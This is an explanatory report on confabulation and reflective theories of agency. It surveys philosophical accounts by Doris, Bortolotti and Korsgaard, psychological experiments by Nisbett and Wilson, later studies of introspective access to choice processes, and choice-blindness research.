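# Confabulation and reflective theories of agency

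## Reflective agency and confabulation: the basic ideas

Confabulation is giving a sincere but ill-grounded explanation for something one has chosen, done or come to believe. Reflective theories of agency hold that people act in the full sense that makes praise and blame appropriate when they think about what to do and act on the result. Many of these theories also seem to assume that people who think in this way are right about their own motives. If healthy people often confabulate, that assumption is doubtful, and philosophers disagree about how much else would have to be given up with it.

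The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, illustrates a real experiment from the 1970s with an invented shopper named Roberto. He sees four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and takes the pair on the far right because of its position. When someone asks him why he chose it, he says that it was the brightest, although it was no brighter than the others. Roberto isn't lying, he has no sense of having guessed, and he gives the kind of reason people usually give for choosing stockings.

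Nobody would blame or praise Roberto for his choice of stockings, but people explain more important choices just as fluently. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, the philosopher John Doris imagines an undecided voter who, in the booth, settles on a candidate promising to restore the country's greatness. If asked why, she would cite that promise. In fact, she would have voted for his rival if his name had not been at the top of the ballot. Being listed first may gain a candidate several percentage points of the vote. The evidence is statistical, so it cannot show that ballot order influenced any particular voter, but it must have influenced some.

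### Reflectivism and the accuracy condition

In one sense Roberto and the voter are plainly agents, because they moved on purpose. Psychologists often use "agent" for anything capable of purposive movement, and infants seem to sort the world in much the same way. In one study, they appeared to treat an unfamiliar blob as an agent if it gave signs of perceiving, communicating and pursuing a goal, all of which honeybees do. Philosophers are arguing about a more demanding kind of agency. Doris calls it morally responsible agency, roughly the way people order their own behavior so that it merits the ethical responses they direct at one another. A dinner companion who jabs you with a fork out of pique merits your anger, but a bee that stings you does not, even if you are reasonably angry about being stung. Doris mostly writes "agency" for the responsible kind, and this report does the same.

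Reflectivism is one account of what people have that bees lack. It holds that to exercise agency is simply to have one's judgments and conduct governed by conscious reflection on what to believe and how to act. Doris adds what he calls a corollary, the accuracy condition, which requires the reflection to be correct about the agent's own motives. The agent identifies the beliefs and desires that bear on her decision, decides in light of them, and acts accordingly. If she later says that she did something because it was right, her judgment that it was right must have been one of the causes of her action.

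The accuracy condition doesn't follow from reflectivism, so "corollary" is not quite the right word. Imagine a woman who thinks hard about whether to report a colleague's error, concludes that duty requires it, and reports him. Her reflection ordered her behavior but got her motive wrong, because the argument from duty persuaded her mostly through an old grudge that she doesn't suspect. Conversely, a man may know after years of therapy that he shouts when he is frightened, and go on shouting. Evidence of confabulation therefore bears directly on the accuracy condition, but it threatens reflectivism itself only where reflection also fails to guide behavior, as it did with the voter. Doris thinks that people have both problems, in that much of what they do is thoughtless and they have little warrant for trusting what they find when they do reflect.

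The condition also shouldn't be too demanding. Mark Alfano, in *The Nietzschean precedent for anti-reflective, dialogical agency*, restates the target as reflection that is "accurate enough." This is fairer, since nobody believes that a responsible agent must know everything about her own mind. But the voter still fails this weaker condition, because she is wrong about what decided her vote.

Doris finds reflectivism throughout the Western tradition, especially among followers of Kant, but some of the philosophers he has in mind fit the description better than others.

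Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, comes close to reflectivism. On her account, an animal's attention stays on the world, while a person can turn hers to her own desires, step back from them, and ask whether a given desire is really a reason to act. While she is reflecting, she cannot proceed without an answer, and having a reason just is having an impulse that withstands this scrutiny. Yet Korsgaard denies that minds are transparent to their owners, and thinks we know our own mental states with no more certainty than we know anything else. So her account has no official accuracy condition, although one can wonder what the scrutiny achieves if the desire being examined isn't the one that moves the person to act.

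Richard Moran reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of self-knowledge. He argues that someone who wants to know what she believes or intends normally considers the reasons for believing or doing the thing, rather than looking for evidence about herself, and that the conclusion she reaches is her belief or intention. She has authority over her own mind because the question is hers to settle. She doesn't need to be a good observer of psychological causes to have this authority, and Moran allows that people can lose it over particular attitudes. But he also holds that anyone who deliberates must take the outcome to depend on her sense of the best reasons, because otherwise deliberating would be pointless. The voter mistakenly took her vote to depend on her sense of the best reasons.

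With J. David Velleman the tie to self-knowledge is tighter. In his *Practical Reflection*, as the publisher, CSLI Publications, summarizes the argument, the thing to do is the thing that would make sense, in that the agent could find it intelligible. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, bases this on a motive. People want to understand what they do, and they can get what they want in two ways, by working out afterwards why they did something or by doing only what they already know themselves to have a motive for. Agents therefore tend to act so as to fit their idea of themselves. He borrows an example from the psychologist Prescott Lecky, of a bright pupil who has come to think of himself as a bad speller and keeps misspelling words in order to stay true to the description. (He thinks Lecky overstated the point, since plenty of other things can make a child spell badly.)

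Velleman himself discusses confabulation, using a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people perform a tedious task and then paid them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $20 still thought the task tedious, while those paid $1 came to believe that it had been enjoyable. On Velleman's reading, neither group knew how strongly the experimenter's authority had pushed them to lie. He thinks $20 seemed enough to explain the lie but $1 did not, so the people paid $1 explained it by an enjoyment that they projected back in time. Velleman, who holds that a desire for self-knowledge motivates agents, thus also holds that people will satisfy that desire with a false explanation.

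Valerie Tiberius states the accuracy condition most plainly. In a passage that Doris quotes, she says that a person who doesn't know her deepest motivations, because she is psychologically complicated or has deceived herself, "is missing something she would need to deliberate well." Even this claim is weaker than it looks, because people who deliberate badly can still be responsible for what they do.

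So Doris expects some of these philosophers to refuse the label. He observes that philosophers routinely disown the views their critics attribute to them, and he doubts that anyone will settle the matter amicably. He stands by his reading of the texts but would rather invite reflectivists to explain in detail how their theories accommodate people like the voter. That seems the right way to take the argument, since a philosopher who disclaims the accuracy condition still needs to explain what went wrong in the polling booth, or why nothing did.

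### What makes an explanation a confabulation

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and entered the discussion from clinical work. Bortolotti describes a patient, Henry, whose memory is poor because of frontal brain damage. He reports correctly that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. He explains the four children by saying they are adopted, though they are his biological children. Henry has no reliable memories to draw on and doesn't realize it, and he fills the gap with whatever is plausible given the rest of what he knows.

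On Bortolotti's account, everyday confabulation has the same structure as the clinical kind, but it occurs in people without brain damage. The person doesn't know some key causes of her attitude or choice, and she makes an ill-grounded claim about them. She often forms further unsupported beliefs too, as Roberto did about the brightness of his stockings, but confabulation doesn't require this. Doris prefers to reserve "confabulation" for patients like Henry and to call the healthy person's version "rationalization," because the parallel between them is imperfect. That choice of term is reasonable, but the argument about agency doesn't depend on it.

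It matters more whether a confabulation has to be false. Some researchers define it as a false claim that the speaker maintains despite contrary evidence. Bortolotti sides with those who require only that the claim be ill-grounded, meaning that the speaker doesn't base it on the evidence that would support it, because people can say something true by accident. Suppose someone chose a nightgown because it was the softest, and gives that as her reason. But her answer came from a general notion of why people buy nightgowns, and she would have given it whatever had influenced her choice. Her explanation is true, but she has still confabulated. Her case is awkward for the accuracy condition because she satisfies it only by luck, and anyone who thinks that agency requires self-knowledge presumably wants more than that.

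It is also easy to mistake an error about the world for an error about oneself. Sylvia, another of Bortolotti's shoppers, picks the right-hand pair of stockings because she believes it is the brightest. She is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them, so she hasn't confabulated. Freya chooses between two nightgowns that really do differ. She takes the one on the right because of its position but says she chose it for its softness. The nightgown is indeed the softer one. Freya believes nothing false about the nightgowns, but her account of her choice is false. Of all these shoppers, she should worry the reflectivist most, because she could never find her mistake by inspecting the nightgowns.

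Roberto and Freya know what they chose, and they sincerely endorse it. Bortolotti stresses this against philosophers who read confabulation as a general breakdown of self-knowledge. Her shoppers don't know how they came to make their choices. This is a narrower failure, but the accuracy condition applies to exactly this kind of self-knowledge.

Confabulation differs from lying because a liar knows that her story is untrue or unsupported. Self-deception is harder to distinguish from confabulation. Self-deceivers have a motive for not seeing the truth, whereas Roberto has no such motive and has simply never heard of position effects. But some people who confabulate do have such a motive. Bortolotti describes a company director who learns at a training workshop that unconscious bias affects hiring, but cannot accept that it affected her own hiring because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian.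 She continues to explain her choices by citing the candidates' experience and confidence.

### Reasons, causes and temptation

Someone who asks "Why did you choose that one?" may want a motivating reason, the consideration for which the chooser in fact acted, or a justifying reason, a consideration that counts in favor of the choice whether or not it moved anyone. Softness counts in favor of Freya's nightgown, so it is a justifying reason for her choice, but it was not her motivating reason. The nightgown's position caused her choice but was neither kind of reason, since she didn't choose the nightgown for its position and would never cite it to justify her choice.

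The ambiguity may excuse the confabulator. Swati, the last of Bortolotti's shoppers, also takes the right-hand stockings because of where they lie, but she understands the question as a request for justification. When she answers that they are the brightest, she isn't trying to report causes, so she hasn't misreported them. Her justification is bad, since the pairs are identical. Bortolotti adds that when people decide rationally, the reasons that motivate them should at least partly reflect the reasons they think good. Still, in some experiments that seem to show failures of self-knowledge, participants may be justifying their choices when the experimenter meant to ask what caused them.

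On Doris's deliberately simple account, taking something as a reason means being willing to use it to justify what one thinks or does. A problem arises when the real causes of an action are things the person would not use in this way. Alfano distinguishes two kinds of case. The first involves what he calls a non-reason, a factor with no bearing on the merits of anything, such as position on a ballot. The second, which worried Nietzsche more, involves a cause that the person would indignantly reject if she heard it accurately described, such as resentment that passes for a love of justice. Discovering a non-reason behind one's vote is embarrassing, but discovering the resentment may change one's view of oneself.

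These cases differ from weakness of will, or akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgment. Doris offers himself as an example. He knows that he will regret eating the salt-caramel donut, and he eats it anyway. He could truthfully explain that the donut is delicious, that he wants it, and that he is often happy to count pleasure as a reason for doing things. He also accepts that he alone is to blame for the consequences for his figure. (Addiction would raise further questions.) In weakness of will, desire overwhelms judgment, whereas the ballot's order settles the voter's choice without engaging her judgment at all, which is what Doris means by bypassing.

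An influence that bypasses reflection can be weak. The voter could probably have disregarded the order of the names easily if someone had pointed it out, whereas most people find a donut harder to resist. She could not resist the influence because she was unaware of it. Weakness of will raises a different problem for reflectivism. The donut-eater knows his motive and his reflection fails to control his behavior, yet eating the donut is surely his own action. A strict reflectivist would have to deny this or accept that some unreflective acts are exercises of agency.

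### The challenge in three steps

With these distinctions in place, the challenge to reflective theories is short.

1. People often misreport their own motives, sincerely and without noticing.
2. If reflectivism and its accuracy condition are true, people exercise agency only when they are right about their motives.
3. So either people exercise agency much less than they suppose, or this reflective account of agency is wrong.

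The opening claim is empirical, but the explanations that Roberto, Freya and the others give after the fact aren't enough to establish it. The accuracy condition is about the thinking that guides a choice, and a false report afterwards doesn't prove that this thinking was mistaken. We also need evidence that the causes people leave out of their reports were missing from their deliberation. With position effects this is a fair inference, since hardly anyone deliberates about where the stockings are lying.

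A reflectivist could also accept the whole argument and hold that agency is a rare achievement, or that reflectivism describes an ideal and doesn't predict how people usually behave. Doris considers such positions defensible but unattractive. He thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that healthy adults are responsible for what they do intentionally, so he counts it against a theory if it implies that agency is scarce. (His full skeptical argument doesn't depend on how common the errors are, only on how difficult they are to rule out in any given case.) The reflectivist can obviously reply that people's failure to meet a standard is not much of an argument against it.

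## Explaining choices without knowing their causes: Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Bortolotti's Roberto is an invented example, but the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a real experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby, as if for a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality. People favored the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. The interviewers then suggested that position had influenced the choice, and virtually everyone denied it, often looking concerned for the interviewer. In a companion study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also strongly preferred those on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices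 with the smell of the garments.

A less familiar experiment from the same article is better evidence than the famous stockings study, because the experimenters planted the cause themselves. They had 81 male psychology students memorize word pairs, some designed to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the word pairs, yet they almost never cited one. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

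When the experimenters asked whether the word pairs had influenced their answers, about a third of the students said that they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that this was real awareness. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the cue could have affected. But the cues only doubled the share of students giving an intended answer, from 10% to 20%, so about half of those who gave one would have given it anyway. Some of them may have been right that they named a detergent because their mothers used it. Even where the cue did make the difference, Nisbett and Wilson concede, it may have done so only in combination with the brand's familiarity.

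People also cite factors that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the mess in the baby's crib. The two versions had the same emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Because they chose the situations this way, the experiments can't show how often people misexplain themselves in daily life, only that people can do so easily and without noticing.

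### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who can't observe why they chose something can still readily explain it because they rely on a theory of what usually causes such choices. Suppose a woman says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people. The music may have been what lifted her mood, though she heard it without noticing its effect. When a friend asks why she had such a good time, she considers what generally makes people enjoy parties, finds good company a plausible cause, quickly checks that the people she most dislikes weren't there, and gives her answer. She feels as if she is looking inward, but she isn't remembering how her enjoyment came about.

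Some of these theories come from culture, which supplies explicit rules, such as stopping because the light has changed, and vaguer assumptions, such as that flowers please the person who receives them. Others come from patterns people notice in their own lives, although Nisbett and Wilson suspect that expectation shapes many of these patterns. When people have neither to draw on, they look for a cause that resembles the effect in meaning. The knit and sheerness of a pair of stockings resemble reasons for liking them in a way that their position doesn't.

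Nisbett and Wilson cite as evidence an older experiment by Norman Maier, which shows how people can credit a plausible cause instead of the real one. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed a cord into motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone who saw the useless hint before the useful one credited the useless one, which looks much more like the solution than a swaying cord does.

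These findings don't imply that people are usually wrong about the causes of their responses. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports whenever the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. But they think that even these reports come from applying a theory that happens to fit. If so, the man is like the shopper who really did choose her nightgown for its softness but would have given that reason anyway.

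According to Nisbett and Wilson, the theorizing feels like direct knowledge partly because people do know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend. They easily mistake this for knowledge of how one mental state produced another. They also seldom find out that their explanations are wrong. For example, an insomniac who blames stress for his sleeplessness can explain a good night's sleep in a stressful week by saying that the stress must have exhausted him.

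### Can an outsider do as well?

If the theory is right and people explain themselves using beliefs that their whole culture shares, then an outsider with a short description of the situation should explain them equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The experimenters varied five things: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee during her interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each of the five things had affected each rating. Other women, the observers, never saw a file. They answered general questions, such as how someone's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

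On intelligence, the readers' reports matched the true effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The observers did about as well, at 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little or no accuracy, with correlations of 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for liking, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

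In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller replied that nothing could refute this position, since Nisbett and Wilson count false reports as evidence of ignorance and true ones as good guesses. This seems too harsh, because it would be a serious problem for the theory if people's reports about themselves were consistently more accurate than observers' guesses. Smith and Miller's better objection is that Nisbett and Wilson never define the mental "processes" to which people supposedly lack access. The problem became clearer when Nisbett and Lee Ross later wrote that nobody can observe a mental process, because nobody can observe one event causing another. Kozuch and Nichols (2011) remark in *Awareness of Unawareness* that, if mental processes are unobservable by definition, we don't need experiments to show that people can't observe their own.

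Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics. Nisbett and Bellows had compared the average report with the average effect, which is weak evidence of whether each woman knew what had influenced her own judgment. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data, comparing each woman's reports with her own ratings, and found small but significant correlations, so the women did know a little about what had influenced them.

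Another complaint was that each participant saw only one version of the file. The experimenters could learn the effect of the spilled coffee only by comparing people who had read about it with people who hadn't, and it seems unfair to expect a participant to detect it from one reading. Nisbett and Ross answered that ordinary life is like this, since we meet a warm instructor or a cold one, never the same instructor in both versions. I think both points are reasonable, but the reply matters more for the debate about agency. A person deciding whom to hire also sees only one version of the candidate, and reflectivists still expect her to know her motives.

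In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that shoppers might deny an effect of position to avoid looking foolish. That worry is weaker for the word pairs, since the students gave their explanations before anyone suggested a cause.

New experiments did not settle the matter. Peter White reasoned in 1980 that if people remember how they reached a judgment, they should explain it better immediately afterward than a week later. According to MacCoun, White asked participants to rate how much they liked 32 fictional people and to say how much each piece of information had affected them. Those who answered immediately were more accurate about three of the five traits. White called this a refutation, but *A constructive replication of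 White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports a reanalysis of his data and a new experiment with 51 undergraduates, neither of which supported him.

Two other studies that MacCoun discusses suggest opposite conclusions about how well people know what influences them. In one, 140 high school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges, and they knew better what had influenced their own rankings than what had influenced their relatives'. In the other, women recorded their moods every day for two months, along with factors such as the weather and the day of the week. Their beliefs about what affected their moods differed greatly from the statistical pattern and were almost the same as outsiders' guesses. The results may differ because people rank colleges by weighing facts about them, but don't arrive at moods that way.

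By the end of the 1980s the debate had stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, credit White's tenth-anniversary review of 1988 with documenting how inconclusive it had become. They also quote White's 1987 judgment that the original claim was untestable, because nobody could tell how much introspection contributed to a given report. To get around this problem, they secretly swapped people's choices and asked them to explain why they had chosen the option they had actually rejected.

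### What the shoppers failed to know

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that position may not have caused the shoppers' choice of stockings. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favor whichever they saw last, they were correct to deny that position as such had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly suggested that shoppers might have a habit of holding out for later items. People also don't always prefer the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists many later studies, with items ranging from highlighter pens to chewing gum, in which people preferred the middle.

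The order of inspection could have affected the choice in two ways. It might have made the last pair look better, in which case the shopper, like Bortolotti's Sylvia, was wrong only about the stockings. Or it might have settled the choice directly, and the shopper came up with the explanation about quality afterwards, as in Roberto's case. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody recorded what the shoppers were thinking as they chose.

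In *Telling Just What We Know*, Renero (2025) makes a related objection, arguing that skeptics about introspection have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. She adds that they also confuse introspection with other activities, such as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. On this view, a shopper could be aware of comparing the pairs and settling on one without knowing what caused her choice. Her wrong answer to "why?" would then be a mistaken causal inference and would not count against the reliability of introspection.

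This is a persuasive defense of introspection, but it does much less to support the accuracy condition. Someone could accurately recall every thought she had while choosing and still be wrong about which of them moved her to act. Kozuch and Nichols think Nisbett and Wilson probably believed that people introspect their mental states and then infer which of those states caused a decision. If so, the remaining dispute is over how good those inferences are and whether people have anything better to rely on.

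### Measuring what people know about their choices

The best evidence that people do have something better comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies, 1,144 people in the United States each made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two movies. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it later.

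The method relies on attribute weights, which represent how much each attribute counts in someone's choices. In an invented example with three attributes, each home has a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute, and the chooser multiplies each score by her weight for that attribute and adds up the results.

| Attribute | Her weight | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
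| Quiet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.65 | 0.59 |

She takes Home A. If she had cared about the kitchen twice as much as about size, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, Home B would have won by 0.74 to 0.44. One choice reveals little about her weights, but after 100 choices a computer can find the weights that best predict what she picked. The researchers compare these fitted weights with the ones she reports. If she reports 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation with her fitted weights is 0.92. If she reports the fitted weights with size and kitchen swapped, it falls to 0.29.

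Some people choose by adding up weighted scores, but others use shortcuts. They may look at a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note only which option is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of these shortcuts too, and found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, which may have made people seem to know less about their own choices than they did.

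Participants knew their weights well. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for movies. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individuals ranged from perfect accuracy to worse than chance, and none of the personality or ability measures the researchers tried predicted who would do well.

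These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty made the worst predictions.

High accuracy alone wouldn't contradict Nisbett and Wilson's view, because they expected people to be right when the causes are noticeable and plausible. Comparing participants with observers is a harder test of that view, and Morris and colleagues made it much more demanding than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method more accurately. The participants had no such incentive but still did better, by an average of 0.17 in the correlation for homes and 0.25 for movies. With correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies,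 the observers could work out a good deal from the choices alone, but the participants knew more.

Their knowledge may not have come from introspection. Someone might remember previous apartment hunts, or have a theory about herself, such as that she can't stand small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and race. But they accept that they haven't ruled it out. Nisbett and Wilson could also reply that they always granted that people have private knowledge of what they attend to and intend. A participant who remembers looking mainly at the size column has an advantage over an observer, even if she never observed one mental state causing another. For the accuracy condition, though, the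 source of people's knowledge hardly matters, as long as they can reliably identify what moved them.

In these studies they often could, because the experimenters had listed the candidates for them. The table gave nine attributes, nearly all of them sensible things to care about, and the questions afterwards covered the same nine. In Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper, by contrast, the influences were an item's position in a row and a memorized phrase about the ocean, which people saw but had no reason to think relevant. The method of Morris and colleagues, which researchers have since applied to language models, isn't designed to find such influences. The statistical models it fits give weights only to the listed attributes, and the researchers shuffled the order of the homes and attributes so that position wouldn't distort the results. If a participant leaned slightly toward whichever home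 was on the right, her reported weights could still match the fitted ones almost perfectly.

Both bodies of work can therefore be correct. The voter in the polling booth might know exactly how much she cares about taxes, schools and national greatness, yet not know that the order of the names decided a close call. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment to combine the two approaches. Researchers would influence people's choices with subtle visual cues, whose effects are hard to guess in advance, and test whether people can report how their way of choosing changed. Morris and colleagues also warn that real choices are seldom presented in tables, and that when social bias is involved, people may not want to know or say what influenced them.

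## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson knew that position had affected their shoppers only because, as a group, they favored the stockings on the right. They couldn't show that any particular shopper was wrong about her reasons, since she might have picked the same pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show such errors in individuals by secretly swapping the photographs that people had chosen. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

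### The card trick

Each of the 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of grayscale photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. After six of these choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of the six cases, he secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. He had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each visible photograph. When the participant pointed, he laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, while his sleeve covered the chosen photograph. The participant picked up the card about two seconds after losing sight of the faces.

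Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. Participants with unlimited time were more likely to notice a swap, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people noticed no more than 27% of the swaps immediately.

The researchers used a broad definition of noticing. During the task, they counted any sign that a participant thought something had gone wrong. Afterwards they asked participants what they thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd, and then revealed the trick. Participants who then claimed to have noticed something like it could go through the photographs and pick out the suspicious ones. A correct pick counted even if the participant also picked unswapped photographs. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed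 odd, they would have recorded only one detection from the interview.

Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described it, as a hypothetical experiment, to everyone who had not yet voiced suspicion. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would notice one in such an experiment.

### What the percentages count

Some later accounts report that participants missed 87% of the swaps, and others report 79.6%. Both figures are correct. Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened, which gives the 87% figure. The 79.6% figure also counts as caught any swaps that participants identified in the interview, but excludes every swap that came after a participant's first detection. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact numbers for this corrected count.

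| Swaps counted | Noticed at the time | Noticed then or later | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 354 | 13% | 26% | 74% |
| Omitting those after a person's first detection | 8.2% | 20.4% | 79.6% |

Johansson and colleagues made the correction because people who catch one swap become suspicious and start looking for others. But the correction lowers the detection rate even if nobody becomes suspicious. Suppose four people out of ten catch all three of their swaps and the other six catch none. The group catches 12 of 30 swaps, or 40%. After the correction, the four who caught their swaps contribute only one each, while the other six still contribute three each, so the rate falls to 4 of 22, or 18%. For most purposes, the uncorrected figures are easier to interpret.

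### Reasons for the wrong face

Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found people's explanations for choices they hadn't made just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations for real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the new face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. For example, one person who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked the woman's dark hair. Other people seemed to remember their original reason, and praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling in the photograph they were holding. Many explanations, such as that the woman had nice eyes, would have suited either face.

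In their 2006 article, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences. They recorded a new group of 80 people and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations given after undetected swaps. Half of the participants answered briefly, while the experimenter encouraged the rest to talk for up to a minute. The researchers compared more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "I suppose," pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, pronouns and linguistic signs of lying. Only two differed, and only in the longer answers. People explaining their real choices used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words, against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7%, against 3.7%). Neither difference is statistically significant after a standard correction for running so many tests, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. The same methods easily distinguished men's answers from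 women's.

A failure to find differences doesn't prove that there are none, as the researchers acknowledge. Even identical wording wouldn't show that people explain real and false choices in the same way, since there are only so many things to say about a stranger's face. Still, Petitmengin and colleagues plausibly suggest that the explanations are similar because people asked to explain a choice simply comment on the picture in front of them instead of trying to remember making the choice. If so, someone holding the right photograph may give a true explanation, but only because the face she is describing happens to be the one she chose. She would be confabulating, like Bortolotti's shopper who cites a nightgown's softness and happens to be right.

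### From faces to moral opinions

In a commentary on the 2006 article, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that the choices were trivial. They argued that people don't care much which of two strangers is prettier, and so may find it easier to invent a reason than to accept that their action went wrong. They suggested testing moral decisions instead. Johansson and colleagues replied that many people have strong opinions about looks. They also described a supermarket experiment in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then were given the rejected one to sample again as if they had chosen it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

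Lars Hall and two colleagues tested choice blindness about moral opinions in a survey published in 2012. People rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed with statements about general moral principles or current issues, and then explained some of their ratings. Before asking for the explanations, the researchers secretly reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had strongly agreed with a claim now appeared to agree strongly with its opposite. The experimenter also restated the reversed position as a question to make sure the participant understood what she was defending.

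Participants noticed about 47% of the reversals, far more than with the faces. But 69% of them accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued for the opposite of a view they had stated. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to object, but they still accepted nearly a third of the reversals when they had marked the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals than others.

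These results show that choice blindness isn't limited to trivial matters, but not that the participants had forgotten what they believed. They were looking at a form that seemed to record their own answers. Many of those who noticed a problem concluded that they must have misread the statement the first time, which was more reasonable than concluding that the questionnaire had changed.

### Noticing without saying so

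Moore and Haggard also suspected that some participants noticed the swaps but were reluctant to tell the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues thought this unlikely. They had tested almost 500 people by then, and many were astonished to learn of the swaps. It would also be odd for people who had quietly noticed a swap to claim that they would notice one if it happened.

This evidence is indirect, and a more recent study gives good reason to doubt it. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer. On eight of 30 trials, the screen showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. After learning about the trick and seeing a sheet with all the pairs, they picked out 84% of the swaps and mistakenly picked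 very few of the unchanged pairs.

Before revealing anything, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changes. This suggests that people did not later identify the swaps only by working out which pictures they would never have chosen. Ten participants had not objected to any swap, yet they later identified about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them. One person reacted to the first two swaps with audible surprise and then explained the choice anyway.

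Grassi and colleagues call this covert detection. It isn't confabulation, because the explanation isn't sincere, or at least the speaker doesn't believe that it explains a choice she made. These participants resemble Bortolotti's Swati, who took a question about causes as a request for a justification. The experimenter showed them a picture and asked for reasons for choosing it, so they gave some.

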